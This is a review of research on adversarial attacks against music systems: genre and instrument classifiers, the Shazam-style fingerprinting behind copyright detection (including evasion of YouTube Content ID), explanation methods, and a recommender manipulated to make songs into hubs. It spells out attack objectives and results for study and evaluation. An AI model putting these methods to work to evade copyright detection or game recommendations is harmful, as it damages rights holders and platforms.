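Kereliuk and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training would help. Training took 50 to 200 passes through the data, and running the full attack on every excerpt in every pass would have been too slow, so they used a one-step attack like that of Goodfellow and colleagues. At each update, they drew random wrong labels for the training excerpts, moved the spectrograms one gradient step towards those labels, and trained the network to give the correct labels for the altered spectrograms.

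The table shows how the networks performed on the Latin music when the attacker tried to make every label wrong.

| Network | Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | ordinary | 63% | 3% | 37.8 dB |
| Fully connected | adversarial | 55% | 6% | 36.5 dB |
| Convolutional | ordinary | 63% | 21% | 9.6 dB |
| Convolutional | adversarial | 56% | 21% | 9.7 dB |

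Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered music by seven or eight percentage points and had almost no benefit. The last column is the fairer test of the defence, because no training can protect a network against changes of unlimited size, but a successful defence would have forced the attacker to make larger ones. The perturbations grew by about 16% for the fully connected network, far less than the variation between excerpts, and did not grow for the convolutional network.

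Kereliuk and colleagues suggested, as a possible explanation, that adversarial examples are densely packed in such a high-dimensional space. A network trained on a few of them would then still fail on the many others nearby.

A simpler explanation is that the networks were trained against a weaker attack than the one used to test them. Training used a one-step attack, which often caused errors but, as Kereliuk and colleagues noted, typically not high-confidence ones. The test attack took many steps. The training spectrograms also skipped the Griffin-Lim projection, so some of them could not have come from any recording.

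Mądry and colleagues later had more success with image classifiers, which they trained on a many-step attack. That attack had a strict size limit, so their figures are not directly comparable with those for Latin music. But their result makes it hard to conclude from the 2015 experiment that adversarial training cannot work for music, since the experiment shows only that one form of it that takes little compute failed on two networks.

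### Attacking without gradients

The 2015 attack needs the network's parameters. In *SirenAttack*, Du, Ji and colleagues (2019) describe a black-box attack that needs only the model's confidence score for each label. They aimed it mainly at systems that recognise speech commands, speakers and everyday sounds, but also tested it on two genre classifiers. They were concerned that a competitor could feed altered songs to a music recommender and spoil its suggestions.

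The attack uses particle swarm optimisation, a search method modelled on flocks of birds. Each of 25 particles is a complete candidate perturbation of the waveform. For a particle $p$ and a target label $t$, the attacker adds $p$ to the recording, queries the model and computes

$$g(x+p) = \max\Big(\max_{j \neq t} O(x+p)_j - O(x+p)_t,\; 0\Big)$$

where $O(x+p)_j$ is the model's confidence in label $j$. This has the same form as the term that Carlini and Wagner minimise, with reported confidences in place of logits. It falls to zero once no other label is ahead of the target.

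In place of a gradient, the swarm relies on the best perturbations found so far. In the standard form of the method, each particle has a velocity $v_i$, which the attacker updates as

$$v_i \leftarrow w v_i + c_1 r_1 (b_i - p_i) + c_2 r_2 (b - p_i), \qquad p_i \leftarrow p_i + v_i$$

Here $b_i$ is the best perturbation that particle $i$ has reached, $b$ is the best that any particle has reached, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Du and colleagues set both $c_1$ and $c_2$ to 1.4961 and lowered $w$ from 0.9 to 0.1 during the search, so the particles range widely at first and then settle around the best candidates. After up to 30 moves, the attacker starts a new swarm that includes the best particle of the old one.

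For music, Du and colleagues attacked two networks that classified GTZAN clips by genre. One was convolutional, and the other combined convolutional layers with recurrent layers, which process a sequence step by step. For each of 1,000 clips, the team tried to produce each of the nine wrong genres.

| Target | Accuracy without attack | Attack success rate | Average SNR | Average time per example |
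|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 89.1% | 89.3% | 15.4 dB | 452 seconds |
| Convolutional-recurrent network | 91.4% | 91.2% | 17.2 dB | 521 seconds |

The success rates are high for targeted attacks without gradients, but the perturbations are large, at about 17% and 14% of the music's amplitude. Du and colleagues describe noise at such levels as less than 3% of the signal, which is correct for power but makes the noise seem quieter than it is. They cite a recording-industry guideline that the SNR must be at least 20 dB for noise to be imperceptible, and argue that their attack can fall below this without affecting what people hear. In the study they use as evidence, 200 people listened to one-word speech commands and still understood the words. This is little evidence about how people would hear noise in a quiet passage of music. They also tested their defences only on speech.

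The choice of clips is another problem. Du and colleagues write that they held out 10% of the data for testing and took the attacked clips from that part. But GTZAN has only 1,000 clips, so an attack on 1,000 of them must have included clips used to train the classifiers. It is unclear whether this made the attack look stronger or weaker, since networks tend to be more confident about music they were trained on.

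The search also requires a confidence score for every label and can require many queries. With 25 particles, 30 moves and up to 300 swarms, it may query the model as many as 225,000 times to alter a single clip, so a service could block it by limiting queries. Commercial speech recognisers return only a transcript, so Du and colleagues tried a transfer attack on them instead, and between 10% and 40% of the altered recordings produced the intended word.

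### From spectrogram to waveform

Some music classifiers take spectrograms as input and others take raw waveforms, so a transfer attack may have to work on a different type of input from the one it was computed on. Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, using GTZAN as their only dataset. They wanted to compute perturbations on spectrograms because waveforms contain many more numbers and take much longer to attack.

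Koerich and colleagues trained one convolutional network on spectrograms and another on waveforms. Both labelled five-second segments and combined the results over each clip. They attacked the spectrogram network with FGSM and with the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps. They then converted the altered spectrograms to audio, using the phases of the original recordings, and gave the audio to the waveform network. Without an attack, the SNR between original and converted audio was above 90 dB, and the waveform network was as accurate on the converted clips as on the originals.

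| Attack | Accuracy of spectrogram network | Accuracy of waveform network | SNR of the audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 77.7% | – |
| FGSM | 17.4% | 28.0% | 14.6 dB |
| Basic iterative method | 11.6% | 33.9% | 20.2 dB |

The iterative method did more damage to the spectrogram network, but FGSM transferred better to the waveform network. A many-step attack might overfit to the network it was computed on, but loudness could explain the result equally well, because the FGSM perturbations had almost twice the amplitude of the iterative ones. Koerich and colleagues also did not test random noise at the same levels, so some of the damage to the waveform network may be an effect of noise in general.

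Koerich and colleagues tested the spectrogram network on the altered spectrograms, not on spectrograms recomputed from the finished audio, a weakness that Kereliuk and colleagues had tried to avoid. The network's accuracy on a playable file may therefore be higher than 11.6%. The waveform network received actual audio, so its figures are better evidence that a perturbation survives the conversion to audio.

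It is less certain how far the attack would transfer to someone else's model. Both networks learned from GTZAN, which Koerich and colleagues split at random, so music by the same artist could appear in both training and test data. If both networks learned to rely on the same artists' sound, they may share weaknesses that networks trained on different collections would not. Koerich and colleagues considered GTZAN's faults irrelevant to a study of attacks.

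The spectrogram network was more accurate with mel spectrograms, at 81.9%, and the iterative attack cut its accuracy to 12.1%. But the method could not turn mel spectrograms back into clean audio. Keeping the original phases does not help, because the mel scale merges the frequencies they belong to. Koerich and colleagues had to estimate the phases with Griffin-Lim, and even unaltered music came out so noisy that its SNR against the original was only 8.7 dB. The attacked versions had SNRs above 42 dB because they were compared with the noisy reconstruction instead of the original recording. Koerich and colleagues call these figures misleading and did not test the audio on the waveform network.

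They also played pairs of original and altered clips to four listeners over desktop speakers. On average, the listeners noticed a difference in every pair, and most described it as a small background noise, far from enough to change the genre. Four people are too few to settle the matter, but Koerich and colleagues had cited SirenAttack for the rule that noise is imperceptible at 20 dB and above, and the iterative attack's average was just above that level.

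## 2019–2020: Attacks on copyright detection

Earlier attacks on genre classifiers targeted research models, and the attackers usually had a copy of the model. Copyright detection let researchers test attacks on systems in commercial use. YouTube's Content ID compares uploaded videos with recordings that rights holders have registered, and lets the rights holders control the matching videos or earn money from them. By 2019 it had brought them more than $3 billion. That year, Saadatpanah and colleagues reported that altered music could evade Content ID. They did not know how it worked, so they computed their perturbations on a model of Shazam, a different system whose developers had published its design.

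### How Shazam recognises a recording

Wang described the method in *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm* (2003). A user recorded up to 15 seconds of music with a phone, and the service searched for the clip among about 1.8 million tracks.

The system computes a spectrogram and finds its peaks, which are cells with more energy than any other cell in the surrounding region. It keeps the times and frequencies of the strongest peaks, spread fairly evenly over the recording, and discards everything else, including how strong the peaks are. Wang calls the resulting list a constellation map because a plot of it resembles a star field. Noise adds false peaks and hides some true ones, but the strongest usually survive. Most equaliser settings leave peaks where they are, so the filtering that changed the labels assigned by Sturm's genre classifiers should have little effect on this fingerprint.

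A single peak does little to identify a recording, because many recordings have a peak at the same frequency. The system therefore pairs each peak with several others in a nearby zone and turns each pair into a hash, a short code made of the two frequencies and the time between the peaks. If each number takes 10 bits, a hash can have about a billion values, compared with 1,024 for a single peak. The hash does not include the peaks' position in the recording, so a passage produces the same hashes wherever the clip begins.

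A hash survives only if both of its peaks do. If each peak independently has a 50% chance of surviving, a pair has a 25% chance. The system compensates by making many pairs. When a peak has ten partners, the chance that it survives along with at least one of them is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or almost 50%.

To identify a clip, the system looks up each of the clip's hashes in the database. For every match, it subtracts the hash's time in the clip from its time in the stored track. If the clip starts one minute into a song, a hash 3 seconds into the clip occurs 63 seconds into the song, a difference of 60. The other true matches also give 60, while chance matches give scattered values. A track's score is the number of hashes that give the same difference. The operator sets the score threshold for a match based on how high wrong tracks tend to score and how many false matches are tolerable, for example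 one in 1,000.

Wang tested the method on a database of 10,000 popular tracks, using clips mixed with pub noise. The system still recognised half of the 15-second clips when the noise was 9 dB louder than the music, or about 2.8 times its amplitude. He also reports that a match can succeed when only 1% to 2% of the hashes survive. An attacker who destroys most of a fingerprint may therefore still fail.

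### Turning the fingerprint into a network

Saadatpanah and colleagues rebuilt the first part of this method as a small convolutional network. Formulas define all its filters, so it needs no training. The first layer smooths the waveform. Without this smoothing, the attack might introduce abrupt jumps that might not affect other systems. The second layer computes the spectrogram, $\phi(x)$. A max-pooling layer then finds the highest value around each cell, and a cell is a peak if that value is its own. The network marks peaks with 1 and other cells with 0, and this map, $\psi(x)$, is the fingerprint. The network does not pair peaks or compare times.

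The map is no use for a gradient attack by itself. A tiny change to the recording usually leaves every 0 and 1 as it was, so the gradient is zero. Saadatpanah and colleagues brought the strengths of the peaks back in. If $x$ is the original and $x'$ the altered recording, their simpler objective is

$$J(x', x) = \sum_i \phi_i(x')\,\psi_i(x')\,\psi_i(x).$$

The loss function adds up the strengths of the peaks that the two recordings share. The attacker lowers this total in small gradient steps and clips the perturbation to the $L_\infty$ budget after each step, as in PGD.

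Saadatpanah and colleagues ran a white-box test of this attack on their own model. It removed 90% of the fingerprint with a maximum change of 0.012 to any waveform sample, and 99% with a maximum change of 0.038, where samples lie between 0 and 1. They describe these perturbations as unnoticeable but report no listening test.

It is less clear whether a complete Shazam-like system would fail to find the song. By Wang's figures, 10% of the hashes would be more than enough for a match. But each hash uses a pair of peaks, while the model outputs single peaks. If the percentages refer to single peaks, a larger share of the pairs is lost. If one peak in ten remained and each survived independently, about one pair in a hundred would survive, which is close to Wang's limit. The researchers note on their University of Maryland project page, *Attacks on copyright systems*, that the number of hashes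 a system needs depends on how its developers balance missed matches against false ones.

### Why the peaks have to move further

The simpler objective has a loophole because it counts a peak as shared only if it is in exactly the same cell in both recordings. The attacker can reduce the total to zero by moving every peak to the next cell. This requires only small changes, because a cell beside a peak is often almost as strong as the peak. If the peak has a strength of 10 and its neighbour 9.9, raising the neighbour by 0.2 moves the peak.

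Such a change is unlikely to fool another system. That system may use longer windows, space them differently or allow for small errors in position, and so treat the old and new peaks as the same. Saadatpanah and colleagues call attacks with this objective brittle, although they give no figures for how well the objective worked on outside systems.

Their second objective requires each peak to leave a whole neighbourhood. Around every original peak $i$, the attacker compares the highest value of the altered spectrogram in a wide region, $W_i$, with the highest value in a narrow region, $N_i$, and minimises

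$$J(x', x) = \sum_i \psi_i(x)\,\max\big(0,\; c - (W_i - N_i)\big).$$

Suppose that the original peak has a strength of 10, the strongest point outside the narrow region but inside the wide one has a strength of 7, and the margin $c$ is 1. At first, the highest value in both regions is 10, so the difference is 0 and the penalty is 1. If the attack lowers everything in the narrow region to 6 or less, the difference is at least 1 and the penalty disappears. The strongest point is now some distance from the old peak and clearly stronger than anything in the narrow region. A detector with a slightly different grid will probably detect the same shift, which makes the perturbation more likely to transfer.

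A strict maximum depends on only one cell, so Saadatpanah and colleagues replaced it with an average weighted towards the strongest cells. This gives the attacker a usable gradient for the other cells too.

They also devised a "remix" variant, in which the attacker chooses a second song and adds a term that rewards peaks near those of that song. This term is the second objective with $W_i$ and $N_i$ exchanged. The standard attack mainly removes frequencies that the system uses to identify the song, and the result can sound unnatural. The remix attack adds new frequencies, so the altered recording sounds as if someone had mixed in other music. Saadatpanah and colleagues consider this more natural even when the perturbation is larger. Their comparison shows again that the size of a perturbation is a poor measure of how it sounds. Duan and colleagues addressed this problem in 2022 by basing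 an attack on listeners' ratings.

### AudioTag and Content ID

The first version of the paper, from 2019, reports tests on 30-second extracts from two songs, "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" by Stevie Wonder and "Tik Tok" by Kesha. The tests targeted Content ID and AudioTag, a free music recognition service with millions of songs in its database. Both services recognised the original extracts but failed to recognise the altered ones. The table shows the largest change to any sample, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

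| Target | Standard attack | Remix attack | Random noise needed for the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioTag | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| YouTube Content ID | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

If silence is at the middle of the scale, a waveform can swing by at most 0.5 in either direction, so the changes are about 6% and 20% of the largest possible swing. Saadatpanah and colleagues judged the change that fooled AudioTag hard to notice. The one that fooled Content ID was quite noticeable, although they still recognised the songs immediately.

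The comparison with random noise is the best evidence that the attack exploited something specific. AudioTag claimed to recognise music despite noise, distortion and changes of speed, and random noise had to be four times as large as the chosen perturbation to defeat it. For Content ID, the factor was about three. Both factors are much smaller than the factor of more than 200 in the earlier weighted-sum example. The comparison is loose because a fingerprint is not a weighted sum, but a perturbation can be expected to lose much of its advantage on a system it was not designed for.

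The paper also lists an $L_2$ size for each perturbation: 0.006 for the white-box attack that removed 99% of the fingerprint, 0.02 for AudioTag and 0.07 for Content ID. Under the usual definition, $L_2$ cannot be smaller than the largest single change, so these numbers are probably averages per sample. If so, the perturbation that fooled AudioTag was more than three times as large overall as the white-box one, even though its largest single change was slightly smaller.

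Saadatpanah and colleagues suspected that AudioTag used a design similar to their model and that Content ID, like most commercial systems, relied on trained neural networks. They chose the Shazam method partly because it was one of the few published designs with known industrial use. They also expected it to be harder to attack than an ordinary neural network. An attacker with a closer copy of Content ID might therefore have needed to change the audio much less. The researchers noted that none of them was an audio expert and that better tools would probably strengthen the attack. They notified the affected companies before publication.

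Saadatpanah and colleagues presented a revised version in 2020 at ICML, a machine learning conference. It replaces the two songs with a dataset of top Billboard songs from the previous ten years, but does not state how many. The perturbations are the same size as in 2019, and the paper now reports that they fooled AudioTag on 90% of the songs and YouTube's Content ID on 67%. Content ID therefore still recognised a third of the songs despite distortion that listeners would easily hear. The new abstract describes the perturbations that fooled the commercial services as audible.

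It is odd that the perturbation sizes are the same for two different sets of music. The Stevie Wonder song dates from 1970 and would not belong in the newer dataset. The researchers may have kept the original sizes and measured how many of the new songs they worked on, but the paper does not explain this. Without the number of songs, readers also cannot tell how precise the 90% and 67% are.

### Are copyright systems especially exposed?

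Saadatpanah and colleagues argue that copyright detection is more vulnerable than most uses of machine learning because people upload files directly, most uploads match nothing in the database, and different works can have similar features.

Direct upload helps the attacker because the perturbation does not have to survive being played aloud and recorded. A platform may recompress the file, but the YouTube result shows that the perturbation survived whatever processing came before the match.

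But direct upload also helps the system, which receives clean audio without the noise found in Shazam recordings, and may receive the whole song. A Shazam-like system can find a match from any passage of a few seconds, so someone uploading a three-minute song would have to disguise all of it. The published tests used only thirty seconds of audio.

An upload that matches nothing in the database can still trigger a false alarm. A phone app that identifies songs can safely return an uncertain match, because the user has presumably recorded a real song. If a copyright system does the same, it may block someone's original work, so its developers have to set a high threshold for a match. A high threshold matters more as the database grows. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, estimate that a service with millions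 of registered items needs a false-match rate of one in ten million or lower per comparison. Even at that rate, a service comparing every upload with a million recordings would wrongly match about one upload in ten.

A high threshold is a weakness only if true matches score close to it. In Shazam's method they usually score far above it, because wrong tracks rarely produce many hashes with the same time difference. The system can therefore recognise a clip from 1% or 2% of its hashes and still make few mistakes. The argument is sound, but the size of the effect depends on how well a particular fingerprint separates true matches from false ones, which Saadatpanah and colleagues did not measure.

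The argument about similar features has the least support. Saadatpanah and colleagues draw it from image classification, where an attacker can easily make a classifier mistake one breed of dog for another because the two look alike. They say only that copyright systems "may suffer from a similar problem". However, an uploader trying to avoid detection only needs the system to miss the right match. Shazam's hashes also overlap very little between recordings. Wang reports that Shazam can identify the right performance among several by the same artist, even when people can hardly tell them apart. Similar features probably matter more for systems that match covers, because those systems have to represent different performances in similar ways.

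### Changes of speed and pitch

Disguising a recording may not require a gradient-based attack. Mills (2023), in *More than 1M modified audio tracks are on DSPs*, claims that streaming services carry more than a million altered versions of other people's music, such as sped-up songs. Mills was writing for Pex, which sells technology for finding such tracks, so the number is not independent evidence. Listeners notice these changes but still recognise the song.

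Shazam's published method is vulnerable to changes in playback speed. If a song plays 5% faster, two peaks that were 2 seconds apart are about 1.9 seconds apart, so their hash changes. The alignment also drifts, because a 15-second clip covers 15.75 seconds of the original. The time differences between matching points in the clip and the original therefore spread over three-quarters of a second instead of staying at one value.

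Later designs tried to make the hashes independent of tempo. The best known, QuadFP, describes each peak's position relative to three others. In *PeakNetFP*, Cortès-Sebastià, Martin and colleagues (2025) compared it with two neural fingerprints on music slowed down to half speed or sped up to double speed without changing the pitch. The database held about 100,000 tracks. They wrote their own version of QuadFP because no public one existed. It worked well for tempo changes of up to 10%, but at half speed it identified only 3.6% of ten-second clips.

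Both neural systems identified more than 90% of ten-second clips at every speed. NeuralFP processes the whole spectrogram, while PeakNetFP receives only the 256 strongest peaks in each second, much the same information as a traditional system. The peaks therefore still contain enough information to identify a song after extreme stretching, and traditional systems fail because of the fixed rule they use to turn peaks into hashes.

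Both networks were trained on pairs of original and stretched excerpts, and Cortès-Sebastià and colleagues tested them on the same kind of change. The test also used only clips that were in the database. The two networks always return their best guess, but a copyright system must be able to report that a clip has no match. A threshold strict enough to prevent false alarms would probably have lowered the scores.

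Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models*, tested a wider range of changes. They built fingerprinting systems on MuQ and MERT, two large models pretrained on unlabelled music, and trained the resulting systems further on distorted recordings. They compared these with NeuralFP and Dejavu, an open-source program similar to Shazam. They altered ten-second clips from 1,000 tracks and searched for matches among 5,000 tracks. The table gives the percentage of clips for which the right track ranked first. The MuQ and MERT results are for the versions in which they also retrained the models' own parameters.

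| Change | MuQ | MERT | NeuralFP | Dejavu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo, 0.7 to 1.5 times | 96 | 100 | 39 | 25 |
| Pitch, up to 5 semitones | 94 | 92 | 91 | 91 |
| Tempo and pitch | 87 | 81 | 55 | 12 |
| Only 300 to 1,800 hertz kept | 63 | 32 | 18 | 9 |
| Compression by a neural codec | 96 | 44 | 10 | 3 |

NeuralFP's 39% for tempo is far below its result in the study by Cortès-Sebastià and colleagues, who had retrained it on stretched music. The retraining may explain most of the difference, which would mean that training matters at least as much as the network's design. Dejavu's 91% for pitch is harder to explain. A Shazam-like hash contains two frequencies, and shifting the music by even one semitone changes both by about 6%, so most hashes should fail to match. Singh and colleagues do not comment on this result, and it does not prove that such fingerprints tolerate pitch changes.

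No system in the table performs well under heavy filtering, and the large models are not always better. When Singh and colleagues removed only the high frequencies, NeuralFP identified 96% of the clips and MuQ 74%. Research on peaks also continues. *POLARIS* (2026) proposes a new way of choosing and grouping them, but it covers only distortions that leave pitch and tempo unchanged.

These studies measure resistance to changes that the developers expected. Saadatpanah and colleagues had already warned that a fingerprint trained on common distortions would still be vulnerable to adversarial ones, and Singh and colleagues leave for future work any changes designed to avoid detection.

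Kazempourradi and colleagues included both kinds of change in a benchmark of openly available fingerprints and watermarks. Watermarks are hidden signals added to a file before its release. The benchmark also covers images and video, and only six of its 35 fingerprints are for audio. Its thresholds keep false matches rare, which is closer to the conditions of a copyright system. On the same altered copies, fingerprints identified more of the audio than watermarks did.

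None of these later studies tested Content ID or AudioTag, so the 2019 and 2020 results do not show whether perturbations of the same size would evade either service now.

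## 2020–2022: Attacks on an instrument classifier and a music recommender

Saadatpanah and colleagues had rewritten the fingerprint as a network with usable gradients, which let them compute their perturbations on the waveform. In 2020, Prinz and Flexer, of Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria, computed perturbations on the waveform to attack a trained music classifier. *On End-to-End White-Box Adversarial Attacks in Music Information Retrieval* (Prinz, Flexer and Widmer, 2021) extended these experiments and used one of the attacks on the recommender of a public music website.

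### Computing the change on the waveform

The classifier names the instrument in a short clip. It is a convolutional network that takes mel spectrograms. Prinz and colleagues made the conversion from audio to spectrogram part of the model, as a series of fixed layers in front of the network. For a recording $x$, the model computes

$$x \;\to\; S = |\mathrm{STFT}(x)| \;\to\; M = BS \;\to\; D = \log M \;\to\; N = \frac{D-\mu}{\sigma} \;\to\; \text{label}.$$

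STFT is the short-time Fourier transform, and $S$ holds the strength of each frequency. The matrix $B$ combines the frequencies into 100 mel bands, and the logarithm puts them on a decibel-like scale. The last step shifts and scales each band to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the training data.

Software can differentiate every step and multiply the results together, following the chain rule:

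$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial N}\cdot\frac{\partial N}{\partial D}\cdot\frac{\partial D}{\partial M}\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial S}\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

This gives one value per audio sample, which the attacker uses to decide whether to raise or lower that sample. Kereliuk and colleagues needed a projection in every round because an altered spectrogram may not correspond to any possible sound. Here the attacker changes only the samples, so every intermediate result is a playable recording.

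Prinz and colleagues report that perturbations at an SNR of around 40 dB are usually either almost inaudible or audible as faint high-frequency noise. This may be because the logarithm makes small changes have the most effect in quiet parts of the spectrum.

### Hiding noise behind one instrument

The 799 clips came from a 2019 sound recognition contest and span 12 labels, including accordion, gong, hi-hat, and male and female singing. The clips last 0.3 to 29 seconds, with a median of 3.3. Most contain isolated notes or a single performer.

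Noise is harder to hide in a recording of a single instrument. A full band's drums, bass and voices cover much of the spectrum and can mask a faint hiss. A single glockenspiel note occupies a few narrow frequency ranges and then fades, so the hiss is easier to hear.

Prinz and colleagues compared FGSM, PGD and two versions of the C&W attack. The first C&W version minimises $\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha L(f(x+\delta), t)$, where $L$ is the ordinary training loss for a randomly chosen wrong label $t$ and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the loss has. The second version replaces the size of the perturbation with a multi-scale spectral loss:

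$$L_{\text{spec}} = \sum_i \Big( \lVert X_i - \hat{X}_i \rVert_1 + \lVert \log X_i - \log \hat{X}_i \rVert_1 \Big)$$

Here $X_i$ and $\hat{X}_i$ are spectrograms of the original and altered clips, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. The index $i$ runs over six window lengths from 64 to 2,048 samples, or 4 to 128 milliseconds at the sampling rate used here. Short windows locate a sound precisely in time but blur its frequency, and long windows do the reverse. A click that a long window spreads over an eighth of a second stands out in a short one, so using six lengths helps catch noise that a single length could miss.

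The logarithmic term penalises even slight noise in the quiet bands where the classifier is easiest to influence. Raising a value from 0.001 to 0.002 adds only 0.001 to the first term but about 0.69 to the second. However, the loss only compares spectrograms and does not account for auditory masking.

### What the attacks did to the classifier

Prinz and colleagues trained the network on 599 clips and attacked the other 200. They tried many settings for each attack. The table shows the settings with the highest average SNR among those that fooled the network on at least 180 clips. FGSM never reached 180, so its row shows its best result.

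| Perturbation | Clips fooled | Accuracy | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.835 | – |
| Random white noise | – | 0.785 | 42.7 dB |
| FGSM | 179 | 0.130 | −24.8 dB |
| PGD | 191 | 0.026 | 16.5 dB |
| C&W | 180 | 0.094 | 43.0 dB |
| Multi-scale C&W | 196 | 0.024 | 39.5 dB |

The clearest comparison is between white noise and C&W, because both have about 0.7% of the music's amplitude. White noise reduced the number of correct answers from 167 to 157, while C&W reduced it to about 19. This shows that the direction of the perturbation causes nearly all of the drop in accuracy. Koerich and colleagues had left out the white noise control in their study of genre classifiers.

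The FGSM result is of little interest because its perturbation is about 17 times as strong as the music and leaves the clips distorted and meaningless. PGD looks better when required to fool only 150 clips. Its average SNR then rose to 40.1 dB, and accuracy was 0.171.

The results do not clearly show which version of C&W is better. The multi-scale version fooled the classifier on more clips, but its perturbations had about one and a half times the amplitude. A separate test aimed to make the classifier label as "accordion" all 188 clips not already labelled that way. C&W failed on four clips and the multi-scale version on seven, with almost the same SNR. But SNR measures only the perturbation's size relative to the clip, which ordinary C&W keeps small, so it may miss the benefit of matching spectrograms. Prinz and colleagues published audio examples but did not run a formal listening test,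 which would have been a fairer comparison.

Both versions probably add more noise than necessary. They stop at the first success, whereas Carlini and Wagner then shrank the perturbation. They also use the ordinary training loss, which Carlini and Wagner had replaced with a function of the logits to get smaller perturbations. But stopping early also leaves the classifier's confidence low. Prinz and Flexer found that it fell from an average of 0.93 on clean clips to between 0.44 and 0.49 on clips altered by C&W or the multi-scale version. An attacker who wanted a wrong answer with high confidence would need a larger change.

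The network's designers had also used the 200 clips to tune it before they were attacked, so its accuracy on the unaltered clips may be too high. Prinz and colleagues repeated the experiments with a separate test set and got very similar results.

They conclude that the classifier must rely on a confounding factor, because such small changes leave the instrument recognisable. The experiment doesn't establish this, since by Goodfellow and colleagues' argument a model that uses only relevant features can be fooled too. It does show that a high score on clean clips is little evidence of how the classifier handles slightly altered ones.

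### Testing explanations with a known cause

Adversarial examples can also be used to test methods that explain which part of a recording led to a classifier's decision. Researchers rarely have a correct answer to check such explanations against, but if adding a perturbation changes the label, they know the perturbation caused the change. *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (Praher, Prinz et al., 2021) used this to test LIME, a popular explanation method.

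LIME treats the classifier as a black box. In this experiment, it divided a spectrogram of about 1.6 seconds into 20 rectangles, five across time and four across frequency. It made 8,192 variants by replacing random selections of rectangles with an average value, and recorded the classifier's output for each. It then fitted a simple model to these outputs:

$$g(z') = b + w \cdot z'$$

Here $z'$ is a list of 20 ones and zeros showing which rectangles are still present. Each weight in $w$ estimates how much one rectangle contributes to the decision, and the rectangles with the largest weights form the explanation.

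The classifier was a network that detects singing, trained on a public dataset of 93 songs, with an error rate of about 11.5%. Praher and colleagues first drew shapes on spectrograms until the detector reported singing where there was none. LIME, a method for explaining a model's predictions, highlighted the shapes. This result alone would probably lead a researcher to trust LIME.

The adversarial examples were a harder test. Praher and colleagues took the three rectangles that LIME ranked highest and added only those parts of the perturbation to the original spectrogram. If LIME had found the cause, the label should have changed again. It changed in 21% to 53% of cases, depending on the type of attack and whether it added or removed "singing". Choosing the rectangles where the perturbation was largest worked better for almost every number of rectangles.

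In another test, they altered a single rectangle and kept the cases where this changed the label. LIME identified the right rectangle less than half the time. Its measure of reliability, the fidelity score, was only slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so a user could not tell them apart.

LIME's ranking may be partly justified, because it ranks what supports the current decision, while the perturbation accounts for the difference between two decisions. If a guitar solo already brings the detector close to reporting singing, and one altered rectangle pushes it over the threshold, LIME could reasonably rank the guitar first. Comparing LIME's weights before and after the attack would show whether the ranking is reasonable for this reason or an error. Even a reasonable ranking would mislead a user who wants to know why the detector made this mistake.

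Attackers can also target a model's explanations. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) computed inaudible changes that distort the explanations of audio deepfake detectors' decisions without changing the decisions.

### Hubs and songs that never appear

Prinz and colleagues also attacked the recommender of FM4 Soundpark, a website where lesser-known artists upload music that visitors can play and download for free. For each song, the recommender suggests the five most similar songs in the catalogue.

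The recommender takes the middle two minutes of a song and describes each short window by 20 numbers that capture the broad shape of the spectrum. It summarises these numbers as a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which keeps their averages and how they vary together but discards their order in time. Two songs with a similar overall sound can therefore be close neighbours even if they share no melody or rhythm. The recommender measures the distance between two songs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their distributions, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become less alike.

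Some songs appear in many more nearest-neighbour lists than others. This is usually measured by a song's $k$-occurrence, the number of other songs that have it among their $k$ nearest neighbours. The average $k$-occurrence is always $k$, because every song has $k$ nearest neighbours. Prinz and colleagues set $k$ to 5 and called a song a hub if it appeared in more than 25 lists. Of the 15,750 songs in their data, 644 were hubs and 5,631 appeared in no list.

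*Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space* (Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues, 2012) attributes hubs to high dimensionality. As dimensions are added, the distances between points become more alike relative to their size. Some points still lie closer to the centre of the data than others, and these are closer on average to all the other points.

As a simplified example, suppose each song is described by 100 independent numbers, each with a variance of 1. The average squared distance from a song to all the others is then 100 plus its own squared distance from the centre. For a typical song, whose squared distance from the centre is 100, the average is 200, and the distances to individual songs vary around it with a standard deviation of about 24. A song with a squared distance from the centre of only 72 has an average of 172, which is lower by 28, or more than one standard deviation. This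 advantage applies to every list at once, and it makes a large difference because only the five closest songs get into a list.

### Making a song into a hub

The attack moves a song towards an existing hub. For a song $x$, the attacker finds the closest hub $t$ and minimises

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{G}_{x+\delta}, \mathcal{G}_t),$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the Gaussian that represents a song. It is the same method as for the instruments, with the distance to a hub in place of the loss for a wrong label. The attacker stops when the song has become a hub or after 500 steps. This is a white-box attack, and it also requires the rest of the catalogue, because the k-occurrence depends on all the other songs.

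Prinz and colleagues repeated the attack with stricter definitions of a hub. The table shows three of the five they tried.

| Lists a hub must exceed | Hubs before | Songs made into hubs | Average lists per new hub | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 644 | 6,381 (40.5%) | 48.5 | 39.1 dB |
| 75 | 83 | 3,080 (19.6%) | 119.6 | 38.8 dB |
| 125 | 14 | 2,244 (14.2%) | 183.0 | 38.5 dB |

At these levels, the perturbation's amplitude is about 1.1% to 1.2% of the music's. Prinz and colleagues describe it as often inaudible, or as high-frequency noise in quieter passages. Even when a song did not reach 25 lists, the attack usually increased its recommendations. The number rose for 92% of the songs that had never appeared in a list and for 93% of the others that were not already hubs.

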